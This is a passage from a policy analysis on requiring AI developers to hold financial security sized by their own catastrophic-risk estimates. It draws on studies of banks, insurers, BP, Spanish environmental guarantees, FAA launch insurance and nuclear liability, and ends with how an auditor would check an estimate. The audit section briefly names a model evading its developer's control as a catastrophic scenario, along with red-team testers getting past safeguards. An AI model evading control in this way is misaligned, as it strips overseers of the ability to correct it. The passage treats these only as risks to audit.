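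A developer has less reason to understate its figure when security is cheaper. If security costs 0.1% of face value a year, understating the figure in the example saves only $28 million, and fear of a concealment claim could easily outweigh that. Self-bonding is the extreme case, because the developer can report a high figure at almost no cost and so has little reason to understate it. But victims would have to rely on the same assets as if there were no rule, so the honest figure would do little to protect them.

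Even if financial security were free and developers didn't deliberately lower their estimates, the winner's curse would tend to make the estimates for the most widely used models too low, and missing scenarios would lower every developer's estimate of expected loss. Developers could add a margin for what they have missed, but they can't derive its size from theory. The best evidence on how far such estimates fall short comes from banks and insurers, whose own models have helped set the capital they must hold.

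## What happened when banks, insurers and an oil company estimated their own losses

Since the 1990s, regulators have let large banks use their own risk estimates to set part of their required capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. A bank that reports less risk needs less capital, so its incentive resembles that of an AI developer whose estimate sets its required security. But banks lose money often, so researchers can compare their estimates with actual losses. Most of the studies below find that banks understated their risk when they had the most to gain from it, typically by 20% to 30%. In calm markets, though, some banks greatly overstated their risk.

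### Trading losses

A bank that trades shares, bonds or currencies calculates its "value at risk", the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in 100. This works like the percentile rule for AI developers, but for much more common losses. The bank scales the figure up from one day to ten and must hold roughly three to four times the result as capital. Regulators count the "exceptions", the days when the bank lost more than its value at risk. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with an accurate model should average 0.63 exceptions a quarter. This is true even of reckless banks, because a bank that takes bigger risks should report a higher figure. If a bank keeps having too many exceptions, its estimates are probably too low.

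Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected these figures for 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. They compared each bank with its own average and removed effects common to all the banks in the same quarter. When a bank started a quarter with one standard deviation less equity (shareholders' money as a share of its assets), it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter, compared with an average of 0.54 per quarter.

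By their estimate, such a bank was understating its trading risk by about 20%. For example, suppose a bank's daily results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10 million. Its value at risk should be 2.33 times that, or $23.3 million. If the bank assumes a standard deviation of $8 million, it reports $18.6 million, and its losses exceed that on about three days in 100 instead of one, or about two exceptions a quarter instead of 0.63. The banks in the sample had to hold an average of $1.7 billion against trading risk in 2008, so cutting that by a fifth would save about $330 million in capital.

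Begley and colleagues think the pattern is unlikely to be entirely accidental. The financial crisis could have broken some banks' models while also wiping out their equity, but the effect was stronger at banks with large trading businesses, which save more by understating risk. It was also almost twice as large after a bank's share price had fallen, when raising new capital is hardest.

They also looked at banks near the point where too many exceptions bring extra scrutiny and a higher capital charge. Banks on course to pass it averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks on course to stay below it. Begley and colleagues argue that a bank already facing the extra scrutiny has less to lose from another exception. This is weaker evidence than the link with equity, because only 24 observations fall in the higher group and a bank with a bad model would also have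 exceptions quarter after quarter.

That link was strongest in the worst markets. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same drop in equity was associated with 4.35 extra exceptions. Capital is scarce for every bank at such times, so banks have more reason to report low figures when regulators most need accurate ones.

Canadian banks, by contrast, overstated their risk for years. In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) examined 7,354 trading days at the country's six largest commercial banks. They found two exceptions where an accurate model would have produced 74, and calculated that the banks had overstated their risk by between 19% and 79%. They attributed this partly to extreme caution and partly to the banks giving themselves too little credit for diversification, the tendency of gains in one business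 to offset losses in another. Banks in the larger international sample were also cautious before the crisis, with only 0.09 exceptions per quarter from 2002 to 2006.

Banks may have been less cautious than they appeared. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that many banks tested their models against profits that included fees and commissions. This income offsets trading losses, so a bank can have few exceptions even if its value at risk is too low. The caution also didn't last. In a student research paper, *Evaluating Value at Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks*, Chen and Zheng counted 47 exceptions in 4,340 trading days at the five biggest Canadian banks during the crisis. That is close to the 43 they expected, but about 40 times the rate that Pérignon and colleagues had found.

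A bank's loss estimates can look accurate on average over many years even if they are too high in good times and too low in bad ones. The international average of 0.54 exceptions a quarter is close to the ideal 0.63, but it combines very few exceptions in calm years with 1.52 a quarter from 2007 to 2009. An AI developer with a long record of cautious estimates for small incidents could still badly underestimate a catastrophe.

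### Different estimates for the same borrower

Banks also estimate each borrower's probability of default, the chance that it fails to meet its debts within the next year. Banks that share a large loan should arrive at similar probabilities, because they are judging the same company.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used data that 15 banks gave American regulators on nearly 15,000 shared loans between 2010 and 2013. They compared each bank's estimate of the probability of default with the median estimate for the same loan. On average, the most optimistic bank's estimates were 25% below the median, and the most pessimistic bank's were 69% above it.

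Banks with less capital tended to estimate lower default probabilities for their borrowers. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates were 0.07 percentage points lower on average. Across whole loan portfolios, the estimates of banks with little capital and those with plenty differed by as much as one percentage point. A difference that large could change the required capital for a typical loan by about a third.

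Plosser and Santos found the same pattern when they compared each bank with itself over time, which makes it less likely that the pattern arises only because banks with little capital are bolder by temperament. The effect was weaker for publicly listed borrowers. Outsiders know more about those companies, so a bank has less room to choose a convenient figure.

Their method compares banks with one another and not with the defaults that followed, so it can't show that the optimistic banks were wrong. Disagreement by itself doesn't indicate shading either. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) also found large differences among nine big American banks, but only a few were consistently high or low. A later study, *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues), links such differences to banks' credit models as well as to their incentives and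 private information. A regulator who saw two AI developers give different probabilities for the same disaster would therefore need more evidence before accusing the developer with the lower estimate of shading.

### What changed when the estimate began to count

Germany provides a more direct test. From 2007, banks there could use their own estimates of default probability to set the capital they had to hold against corporate loans. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, only 45 applied to do so, all of them large. They moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. So for several years, each bank's estimates determined the required capital for some of its loans but not for others.

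*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared the default probabilities that two banks reported for the same company in the same year, where the estimate affected required capital at only one of the banks. That bank's estimate was 22% to 29% lower.

Between 2008 and 2012, banks reported an average default probability of 1.8% for loans under the new system, but 2.1% to 3.0% of those loans defaulted each year. The same banks' estimates for their remaining loans were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

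Banks had generally moved the portfolios with the best models and data first. These models were slightly better at predicting which companies would default, but they still underestimated the probability of default overall. Better risk science at an AI lab might similarly help it rank its dangers without leading it to estimate the total more honestly.

The error was largest for the loans that looked safest. In the quarter of loans with the lowest reported probabilities of default, banks reported an average of 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted, about nine times as many. A slightly lower probability also saves the most capital on these loans. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion in capital, or 76% more than they held against the unsecured part of all the loans. The safest-looking quarter accounted for €24.4 billion of that.

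The banks that adopted the new system also expanded their lending by about 9% relative to those that didn't. Regulators had intended to give them some advantage by setting the new requirements slightly lower, as a reward for paying to build models, but the low estimates made the advantage bigger. This is much like the earlier worry that the AI developer with the lowest estimate will grow fastest, except that here the low estimates came at least partly from the rule.

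### Whether the banks knew

None of these studies shows directly that a banker reported an estimate they didn't believe. The best evidence that banks knew about the extra risk is the interest they charged. German banks charged an average of 8.8% on loans under the new system and 7.9% on the others, even though they reported the first group as safer. Behn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the banks knew about the risk and didn't report it to the supervisor. It isn't proof, because interest rates also depend on the terms of the loan, and the researchers had to infer the rates from other records for a small part of their sample.

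Plosser and Santos found something similar in America. The default probabilities that banks with little capital reported explained less of the interest rates they charged than those reported by better-capitalized banks. Their lending staff apparently set rates using information that was missing from the regulatory estimates.

The timing of the German errors makes deliberate falsification less likely. Banks did not cut the probabilities on existing loans as soon as those loans moved to the new system, although that would have been the easiest way to save capital by changing numbers. The errors were bigger for loans granted after the reform than for loans granted just before it, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and one point in 2010.

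Behn and colleagues suggest that banks became less likely to record unfavourable "soft" information, such as a loan officer's doubts about a company's managers. This could have happened without any employee intending to mislead the regulator. Behn and colleagues say their paper isn't about outright fraud, and they compare the result to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

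Choices about method can have the same effect. A bank that calculates its value at risk from past prices typically uses one to three years of them, and a calm period gives a lower figure than a turbulent one. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on such choices and found that banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods. In separate work, Sizova used a larger set of banks' trading figures than Begley and colleagues had and found further evidence of underreporting.

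A rule that punished only lying would probably have missed much of this. Each bank could defend its choice of data or method, and supervisors had approved many of the models. An AI developer would have even more freedom to choose its data and method, since there is no standard approach.

### Insurers' reserves for claims

Insurers' estimates are also tested against actual losses, but more slowly. An insurer may take years to settle a claim, so it sets aside a reserve based on its estimate of what it will have to pay. If it expects to pay $1 billion but records only $900 million, it looks $100 million richer. The shortfall shows as it settles the claims, but for injuries that take decades to appear, this can be long after the managers have left.

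In a 1992 study of American property and casualty insurers, the accounting researcher Kathy Petroni found that financially weak companies underestimated their claims more than others did. The effect was larger for insurers close to attracting regulators' attention. Like the bank studies, this one shows a bias in line with incentives but does not show what managers privately believed. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because an insurer that underestimates its claims will charge too little and may become weak as a result.

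### BP's estimate of the Deepwater Horizon spill

In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, killing 11 people, and oil began pouring from the oil company BP's well into the Gulf of Mexico. Investigators could compare a public estimate of the flow rate with BP's internal ones. The flow rate helped determine what BP might owe, since federal fines for an oil spill can rise with the number of barrels, though it didn't set any capital requirement. BP had data that outsiders lacked.

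BP told investors in three filings that oil was flowing at about 5,000 barrels a day. In August, a group of government and academic experts estimated the flow at between 52,700 and 62,200 barrels a day, more than ten times as much. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2012), alleged that when BP first gave its figure, it already had at least five calculations, estimates or data sets pointing to a much higher flow. BP's internal figures for the potential flow went as high as 146,000 barrels a day. Its executives still dismissed higher outside estimates as scaremongering, and the company never corrected its filings.

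BP's internal estimates weren't all accurate either, as 146,000 barrels a day was more than twice the official figure. But according to the SEC, the 5,000 barrels a day that BP presented as its current estimate was at or near the bottom of the ranges in its own analyses, which had upper limits many times higher. An AI developer that believes the yearly chance of a disaster is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 could do the same by filing 1 in 1,000. A regulator would learn more by asking for the whole range and the documents behind it.

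The evidence of intent is stronger here than in the bank studies, but still incomplete. BP agreed to pay $525 million to settle the SEC's fraud charges, so those charges never went to trial. In the criminal case, it agreed to plead guilty to 14 charges and pay $4 billion, according to ThinkAdvisor's *BP to Pay $4.5 Billion in Gulf Spill; SEC Levies Huge Penalty* (2012). Most of the criminal charges concerned the 11 deaths, but one was for obstructing Congress by withholding documents and giving false information about the flow rate. A jury later acquitted the executive whom prosecutors had accused of lying to investigators about the flow rate.

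The SEC also charged one of BP's crisis managers with insider trading, alleging that he received non-public flow estimates within days of starting work on the spill (ThinkAdvisor, *SEC Charges Ex-BP Crisis Manager With Insider Trades*, 2014). If that is true, people running the cleanup had the higher estimates while BP was giving investors lower ones.

BP's $525 million penalty was the third-largest in the SEC's history at the time. The AI developer in the earlier example saved $1.4 billion a year by understating the chance of a grid attack, so it would recover a penalty of that size in less than five months.

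### How far this applies to AI developers

The bank studies suggest that a shortage of capital is a good predictor of which firms will understate their losses. Banks short of capital understated most. German banks with plenty of capital didn't understate on average, and estimates in the best-capitalised group were slightly too high. A rich AI developer might therefore report fairly honestly for years. The risk of understatement would grow if investors became less willing to fund the developer while it still had to pay for computing power it had promised to buy. If funding became scarce across the industry, all the developers might lower their estimates at once.

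The banks' errors are a poor guide to how large a developer's might be. German banks had to use a model internally for at least three years before supervisors would approve it, and then had to check it every year against actual defaults, yet they still understated default probabilities by more than a fifth. AI developers would start without any comparable record. The ninefold error on the safest-looking loans may be a more relevant warning than the 20% to 30% averages, because it concerns the rarest events in the data. It is only a warning, because defaults on very safe loans are still far more common than AI catastrophes.

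An error that large soon shows up in loan defaults. A bank with 1,000 of those safest-looking loans would expect less than one default a year but see about five. Now suppose that five AI developers each report a 0.067% yearly chance of causing a grid attack, when the true chance is 0.2%. If the risks are independent, the chance of 20 years without an attack is 82% at the true rate and 94% at the reported one, so a regulator who saw no attacks in that time would learn almost nothing about which rate was right.

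A regulator could make the comparison that exposed BP without waiting for a disaster. It could check a developer's filed estimate against the figures the developer uses for other purposes, such as deciding whether to release a model or briefing its board. A large gap would be a reason to investigate, as with the German banks' interest rates. But the check would work only if the developer were required to produce and keep such figures, because otherwise it could stop writing them down.

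## How regulators put money behind operators' estimates in other industries

Banks and insurers have losses often enough for supervisors to compare estimates with actual losses. Regulators of factories, rocket launches and nuclear plants face a problem closer to that of AI, because the accidents that worry them most are rare. A Spanish factory calculates its own required sum, the American launch regulator calculates one for each rocket company, and American nuclear law fixes the amounts in advance. These arrangements affect how much an operator can gain from a low estimate and who pays if the estimate is wrong.

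### Spain's environmental guarantee

The closest precedent for basing AI developers' required insurance or safety funds on their own estimates is Spain's environmental liability law, Law 26/2007 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2007). Operators of listed industrial activities must repair environmental damage they cause, even if they were not at fault, and their liability has no upper limit. Unless exempt, they must also hold a financial guarantee, and they determine the minimum amount themselves using criteria set by the government. The European directive behind the law let each country decide whether to require such guarantees.

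*Real Decreto 2090/2008* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2008), amended in 2015, sets out the criteria. The operator lists possible accident scenarios, estimates the probability of each, scores the damage it would do, and multiplies the two to get its risk. The operator then selects scenarios, from least to most damaging, until they make up 95% of the total risk. The most damaging scenario selected is the reference scenario, and the cost of repairing its damage sets the guarantee. The operator adds at least 10% to cover preventing and containing damage.

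An invented chemical plant might have four scenarios:

| Scenario | Yearly probability | Damage | Probability × damage | Running share of total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small spill | 10% | €100,000 | €10,000 | 21% |
| Tank leak | 1% | €2 million | €20,000 | 63% |
| Fire with polluted run-off | 0.2% | €8 million | €16,000 | 96% |
| Explosion | 0.005% | €40 million | €2,000 | 100% |

The spill, the leak and the fire together pass 95%, so the fire is the reference scenario. The guarantee is €8 million plus 10%, or €8.8 million, and the explosion doesn't affect it.

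This rule can behave very differently from a percentile rule, though the two look similar. Suppose the plant installs better tanks and halves the chance of a leak. Total risk falls from €48,000 to €38,000, and the spill, leak and fire now make up only 94.7% of it. The explosion therefore becomes the reference scenario, and the guarantee more than doubles to €20 million, the legal maximum, even though the plant is safer. A percentile rule would have left the guarantee unchanged, because the chance of a loss above €8 million is the same as before.

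Shading the estimate lowers the required guarantee here too. If the plant believes that the chance of an explosion is 0.01%, reporting it honestly leads to a guarantee of €20 million. Reporting 0.006% brings the guarantee back down to €8.8 million. No regulator could use the plant's accident record to distinguish between those two probabilities.

With heavy-tailed losses, the rule tends to select the worst scenario on the list. It would require the AI developer with three scenarios to hold $1 trillion, because the outage and the grid attack make up only half of its expected loss. To get the epidemic out of the calculation, the developer would have to report it as 19 times less likely. A change that large is harder to pass off as an honest difference of opinion than the small changes that were enough under the percentile rule. But no developer could hold $1 trillion, so such a rule needs a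 cap.

### Official tools, exemptions and the cap

Operators originally had to price every scenario. *Real Decreto 183/2015* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2015) simplified this by introducing an index of environmental damage. Operators calculate the index using published tables of coefficients, which depend on the substance released and the natural resource it would reach. They need to calculate the repair cost only for the reference scenario. A higher index should mean greater damage, but according to the decree, no formula connects the index to real costs. For simplicity, the plant example uses euros throughout.

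The tables leave the operator less room to choose a convenient damage figure than if it came up with its own, but the operator may never work out what its worst accident would cost. The plant in the example would estimate the cost of the fire but not of the explosion. A similar rule for AI would let developers skip analyzing the scenarios that most need it.

If nature would repair all the damage in the reference scenario on its own, the cost of repair, and so the required guarantee, could be close to zero. To prevent this, the regulation instead uses the most damaging selected scenario that requires active repair.

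Spain also provides standard risk models for particular industries. These describe common accidents and suggest how to assign probabilities and measure damage, but each operator must adapt them to its own site. Some industries with small, well-understood risks can use simple tables instead. A technical commission of national and regional officials reviews these tools before operators use them. An official computer program, MORA, determines whether operators need a guarantee and how large it should be, according to Consorseguros' *Competencias administrativas y coordinación en la aplicación de la normativa*.

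These tools seem to make analysis much cheaper. *Resultados del estudio sobre la experiencia adquirida por los operadores*, a survey by Spain's environment ministry (MITECO), found that the average risk analysis cost €10,469 and that 73% cost €6,000 or less. For sites in the ministry's highest-priority group, the average was about €6,600 for operators that used an official industry model or guide and €52,700 for those that did not. Part of that gap may be because unusual or complicated plants are less likely to have a suitable model.

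AI developers could share a similar library of scenarios. A developer would then need a reason to leave out a disaster that all its competitors had listed. But a mistake in the library would affect every estimate, and a regulator comparing developers with one another wouldn't notice it.

An operator needs no guarantee if its analysis produces a figure below €300,000. Between €300,000 and €2 million, it is exempt if independent bodies certify that it follows a recognised environmental management system. An operator just above either threshold can therefore also gain from a small reduction in its figure. For example, a plant without such a certificate that lowers its figure from €310,000 to €290,000 no longer needs a guarantee, though it still has to sign a declaration about its analysis.

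The €20 million cap reduces the gain from understating the largest estimates. A plant whose reference accident would cost €250 million saves nothing by reporting €25 million, because it has to hold €20 million either way. The cap limits only how much the plant must secure, not what it owes. For damage to water, wildlife and shores, the guarantee covers only restoring the damaged resource itself, not the further measures the law can require to make up for what was lost.

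If the explosion happened at the example plant, repairs would cost €40 million and the guarantee would provide €8.8 million at most. The operator would owe the other €31 million. If it couldn't pay, the public authorities could do the repairs themselves and try to recover the cost from the operator, but they might not be able to if it is bankrupt.

### What counts as money in Spain

The operator can use an insurance policy, a guarantee from a bank or similar lender, or a reserve fund invested in assets backed by the public sector, but not its own unsupported promise to pay. It may take up to five years to fill a reserve fund, but must hold insurance or a bank guarantee in the meantime. The guaranteed money can pay only for environmental liabilities, and the operator can't pledge it to a lender. If claims use up more than half of the money, the operator has six months to replace what was spent.

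A similar rule would stop an AI developer from counting the same cash as both security for victims and money for its next data centre. Like any safety fund, the reserve fund is still weak in that no outsider loses money if the estimate was too low.

Pollution can take years to appear, by which time the insurance policy may have ended. Spain therefore adds a surcharge to premiums to pay for a compensation fund, run by the public body Consorcio de Compensación de Seguros. The fund extends the original cover for as many years as the policy was in force, up to an overall limit of 30 years. It doesn't pay more than the guaranteed sum, so it doesn't cover the shortfall if the operator's estimate was too low. An AI rule might need a similar fund, because people could keep using a copied model long after its developer had closed and stopped paying premiums.

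### How Spain dropped outside verification

Under the original regulation, an accredited outside body had to verify each risk analysis. The public authority then checked that the operator's proposal met the formal requirements and set the amount of the guarantee. The 2015 decree removed both steps. An operator now signs a declaration that it has done the analysis and holds the guarantee. The authorities must still have systems for checking compliance, but nobody outside the firm has to examine the estimate before it takes effect.

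Spain's government abandoned verification to reduce administrative work and simplify the process. The guarantee did not become compulsory for any industry until October 2018, so the government made this decision before it had seen the full system operate or found out whether verification made estimates more accurate.

The same decree reduced the number of operators that needed a guarantee. It kept the requirement for sites with large amounts of dangerous substances, larger industrial plants that need an integrated pollution permit, and the most hazardous mining-waste facilities. Operators of the other listed activities remained fully liable for any harm but no longer had to hold a guarantee or do a risk analysis, on the grounds that these activities had little potential for serious damage and few accidents.

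There was a case for exempting some activities, as the European Commission had recommended in 2010 that countries with compulsory guarantees introduce them gradually, cap them and leave out low-risk activities. But an operator that doesn't analyse its risks can't easily discover that it was wrongly exempted. The decree tried to address this by ordering a new study of the exempt activities within five years.

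The legal scholar José Miguel Beltrán Castellanos (2016), in *Responsabilidad medioambiental*, argued that successive reforms had put the effectiveness of the whole liability system at risk by leaving many potentially polluting businesses with neither an analysis nor financial backing. Spain introduced several of the exemptions during and after its financial crisis, and governments are under pressure at such times to cut costs for businesses. An AI rule could face similar pressure when investment in the industry slows, which is also when the bank studies suggest that developers' estimates would be least reliable.

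The remaining requirement took effect slowly, with deadlines running from October 2018 for the highest-priority industries to October 2022 for intensive pig and poultry farms, 15 years after the law passed. AI capabilities can change a lot in one year, so a similar timetable would leave most of the risk unsecured while officials were still writing the rules.

The ministry's survey received 127 questionnaires in 2021, each meant to describe a single site. In 47 of them, operators said their risk analysis had revealed something to improve, and 40 reported new or changed safety measures. These ranged from better signs and more frequent inspections to a €1.5 million project to automate a plant and replace its tanks. About 85% of respondents called the analysis useful for making decisions about environmental risk.

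Of the 40 operators that took new safety measures, only six said their guarantee had fallen as a result, and two of those became exempt because of the reduction. One reason so few saw a reduction may be that the formula bases the guarantee on the cost of a single scenario, which often stays the same when a measure makes an accident less likely. The operators seem to have acted on what they learned from the analysis rather than to save money.

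Operators chose whether to answer the survey, so those that took the analysis seriously may be overrepresented. The ministry also didn't compare the estimates with later accidents. The results suggest that requiring estimates can lead firms to find and fix hazards, but they don't show whether the estimates were honest.

### Maximum probable loss for rocket launches

In American commercial spaceflight, the regulator calculates how much insurance a company needs, rather than the company itself. Under *Part 440—Financial Responsibility* (eCFR, 2006), a company that wants to launch a rocket gives its data to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which consults other federal agencies whose staff or property the launch could endanger. The FAA has 90 days to produce a figure once it has all the required information.

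The figure is the "maximum probable loss", the largest loss that someone could reasonably expect from the launch. Harm to the public counts as reasonably expected if its probability is at least one in 10 million. For government property and personnel involved in the launch, the threshold is one in 100,000.

The threshold of one in 10 million applies to a single launch, but it is far stricter than the 0.1% a year in the AI example. A company that launched 100 rockets a year, each exactly at the threshold, would have about a one in 100,000 chance each year of exceeding its insurance, which is 100 times lower than 0.1%. The accuracy of such a figure depends on the model and the data.

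The company still influences the result because it supplies the data. It must keep the data accurate and complete and promptly report any changes in writing. The FAA can revise the figure at any time before the launch activity ends. It can also suspend or revoke the licence of a company that breaks the rules, which gives the company something to lose before a disaster. If the law required developers to get permission to release a model, an AI regulator could similarly make that permission depend on accurate data.

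Required insurance for harm to the public can't exceed $500 million, or the most that the world insurance market offers at a reasonable cost if that is less. For government property, the limit is $100 million. The link to the market avoids requiring insurance that nobody sells. But if an AI law had the same provision in late 2026, the market might limit required cover to a few hundred million dollars, judging by OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover, and the size of the estimate would then make little difference.

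The rules also protect victims from problems between the company and its insurer. The insurer can't cancel its obligation because the company went bankrupt or stopped paying premiums. If one insured party breaks the terms of the policy, the others keep their cover. A company can use another form of security instead of insurance if it shows that it would be equally able to pay claims.

As of July 2026, the regulations also provide for the federal government to cover up to $1.5 billion, plus inflation since 1989, of claims above the required insurance. They secure no money for losses beyond that. If the FAA sets the required insurance too low, taxpayers start paying sooner. The FAA's *CSLCA Section 102 Report to Congress* (2021) acknowledges that the accuracy of the agency's method "directly affects the probability that the government will incur cost".

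The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined that method in *Commercial Space Launches*. It found the government's potential cost unclear, partly because that cost depended on how the FAA calculated the maximum probable loss, and recommended that the FAA review the method and keep reassessing it. Giving the calculation to a regulator removes the company's direct incentive to report a low number, but the regulator's model can still be wrong, so someone else has to check it. The GAO could do so as an outside auditor.

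The arrangement is also untested. When the GAO wrote its report, no claim from the public had ever exceeded a launch company's insurance in the United States or the other countries the GAO considered. This could mean that the insurance requirements were high enough, but it could equally mean that no rocket had yet crashed where it would cause large losses to the public.

Some of the most important inputs are policy choices. SpARC, a committee that advises the FAA, recommends keeping the value of each casualty at $3 million and raising the main probability threshold from one in 10 million to one in a million. Suppose a launch has a one-in-three-million chance of causing 100 casualties, and no other outcome is as costly. This $300 million loss counts under the existing threshold but wouldn't under the proposed one, so the company could buy less insurance without making its rocket safer. The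 value per casualty also affects the estimate. The same accident would cost $1 billion, twice the insurance limit, if all 100 people died and each death were valued at the $10 million that some AI risk researchers use.

Estimating potential losses would be harder for an AI regulator than for the FAA. The FAA can use a rocket's route and the number of people under it, and insurance for an orbital launch usually has to last only until about 30 days after the rocket releases its payload. AI developers deploy models for months or years, change them during that time and serve customers who may find unexpected uses for them. A regulator could still set some inputs itself, such as the value of a life or the cost of a day without electricity, even if it had to rely on developers for others.

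### Coal self-bonds and Alberta's clean-up total

The Spanish and FAA systems both require money from a source other than the operator's general funds, or something equally reliable. The bankruptcies of several American coal companies in 2015 and 2016 show why this matters. Regulators had let those companies self-bond, which meant guaranteeing the cost of restoring mined land with only their own promise to pay.

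A self-bond fails if the company goes bankrupt, even if the estimate behind it was perfect. An AI developer could go bankrupt without causing an accident, because a competitor's product was better or investors stopped funding it, and harm from a model it had already released could appear after the bankruptcy.

Oil sands mines in Alberta provide security under a provincial programme. In 2018, journalists reported that the regulator's internal figure for the oil industry's clean-up liabilities was far higher than the total it had published. Internal figures can be rough or deliberately pessimistic, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the published total was wrong. But the public can't judge which figure is better if it sees only the lower one. BP's investors faced the same difficulty during the oil spill, although in Alberta it was the regulator that had both figures.

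If an AI regulator made its own estimates, it might also have reasons to prefer low ones, such as avoiding criticism for having let the risk grow. It could reduce that temptation by publishing a range and the assumptions behind the highest and lowest figures.

### Nuclear liability without an estimate

The Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents in the United States, doesn't rely on self-reported figures. It fixes the layers of money available to victims, so a plant's owner can't reduce them by claiming that its reactor is safer than others. Compensation also doesn't depend on anyone having predicted the accident that occurred.

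Estimates still affect the price of the insurance. Nuclear insurers already model how accidents could happen, as Trout expects AI insurers to do, and they send specialised engineers to inspect plants regularly. If they underestimate the risk, they charge too little and may lose money, but the amount of cover available to victims stays the same. In Spain, by contrast, a low estimate directly reduces the money available for repairs.

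The nuclear industry also checks itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice among them. A mutual insurer owned by nuclear companies requires its members to join. According to Trout, when one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the nuclear regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer were dismissed as a result. An inspector that can threaten managers' jobs can influence them while they are still in their posts, long before a low estimate would be proved wrong.

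Trout points out that a firm's ability to pay limits its liability anyway. A legal cap on liability can therefore leave victims better off if the law also requires insurance for the full capped amount. Suppose a company has $5 billion in assets, unlimited liability and $2 billion of required insurance. After a $30 billion accident, victims can get at most $7 billion. If the law instead caps liability at $20 billion and requires insurance for all of it, they get $20 billion.

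Trout regards the nuclear system as a successful precedent for AI, but America has had too few serious nuclear accidents to show whether the required amounts are adequate for a very bad one. A legislature has to estimate the risk to set those amounts, but it can make one estimate for the whole industry, in public, instead of accepting a separate one from each company.

A fixed amount would ignore differences between AI models unless the law sorted them into categories. Categories would give developers a reason to argue that their model belonged in a lower one, or to design it to fall just below the threshold.

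### Limiting the gain from a low estimate

A rule for AI could combine these approaches by letting the developer's estimate change the required sum only within limits. In the earlier example, understating the estimate cut the required security from $30 billion to $2 billion and saved the developer $1.4 billion a year.

A ceiling of $10 billion, like Spain's cap but much larger, would reduce the saving from understating the estimate to $400 million, because an honest developer would have to hold only $10 billion. Two-thirds of the losses from a $30 billion attack would then be unsecured even if the developer were honest. With a minimum of $10 billion and no ceiling, an honest developer would still hold $30 billion and could save $1 billion a year by understating its estimate. Victims would be sure of at least $10 billion whether or not it did so. If the minimum and the ceiling were both $10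 billion, as in the nuclear approach, understating the estimate would save nothing.

A narrow band might be a reasonable compromise. If required security could vary only between $10 billion and $15 billion, a developer with real evidence of lower risk could save up to $250 million a year, and one that understated its risk could gain no more than that. The regulator would also have less reason to argue over every percentage in the estimate. It could focus on whether the developer had shown that the evidence justified the lower end of the band, and require the full $15 billion if it hadn't.

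## Independent audit of the estimate

Someone has to decide whether the evidence supports the developer's figure, even if the rule lets that figure move only within a band. A regulator may not have enough specialists to do this for every firm, so it might rely on outside auditors. Spain dropped outside verification too early to show whether audits make estimates more accurate. A field experiment with factories in India gives better evidence. It suggests that whether audits help depends a lot on who chooses and pays the auditor and whether anyone checks the auditor's work.

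### What the auditor would do

No accepted standard appears to exist for auditing a developer's estimate of catastrophic AI liability, but the steps follow from how the developer builds the estimate.

The auditor should start by writing its own list of scenarios before reading the developer's, because gaps are harder to notice after reading a finished list. It could then compare the two, look at what other developers had filed, and search the incident log for near misses that fit none of the scenarios. Legal definitions can serve as a minimum checklist. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, counts a model that evades the control of its developer or user as a source of catastrophic risk. The developer in the earlier example listed no such scenario, so the auditor would ask it to add one or explain why it hadn't.

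Next, the auditor would trace each probability to its evidence. The 0.2% for the grid attack is the product of three figures (20%, 10% and 10%). The auditor would ask who produced each figure, from what data, and whether anyone in the firm had reached a different one. It can find out how the developer chose the people who estimated the 20% chance that a serious group tries, though it can't confirm the estimate itself. If the developer asked twelve experts and used the five lowest answers, the result would be too low even if all twelve were honest.

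The auditor can test the safeguards directly by rerunning the developer's evaluations. Suppose the developer's testers got past the safeguards in 7 of 100 attempts, and the developer reports 7%. If the true rate were 10%, 100 attempts would still produce seven or fewer successes about one time in five. To have a good chance of telling 7% from 10%, the auditor would need roughly 700 independent attempts. The effort could be worthwhile, because errors of this size in all three figures cut the required security from $30 billion to $2 billion.

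To test the harm model, the auditor would change one assumption at a time and see how much the estimated loss changes. For example, if an independent lawyer thinks a court would make the developer pay for all the harm from the grid attack instead of half, the estimated loss doubles. The auditor would also look for mistakes such as multiplying the averages of quantities that rise and fall together. If the regulator has already set the value of a life, the developer and its auditor can't negotiate over it.

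Finally, the auditor would recompute the total and report a range. Suppose it finds that the three figures for the grid attack could be as low as 14%, 7% and 7% or as high as 25%, 12% and 12%. The yearly probability of an attack is then between about 0.07% and 0.36%. Across that range, the expected loss from all three scenarios varies only from about $160 million to $250 million, but the security required under the percentile rule jumps from $2 billion to $30 billion at a yearly probability of 0.09%. Reporting this threshold would make the regulator's job much easier, because it would only have to decide whether the evidence shows that the probability is below 0.09%. Here the range extends above 0.09%, so the evidence doesn't show this and the regulator could require the full $30 billion.

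For the epidemic, the auditor might find no evidence in the file to show whether the probability is one in 100,000 or one in 1,000. It should then say that it can't verify the figure. Signing off on the whole estimate would make the developer's guess look better supported than it is.

### What the auditor needs to see

An auditor who sees only the final report can check the arithmetic but little else. The auditor also needs access to the models, including unreleased ones, internal-only ones and versions without safeguards. Other necessary evidence includes interviews with staff without their managers present, incident logs, abandoned test results and earlier drafts of the estimate.

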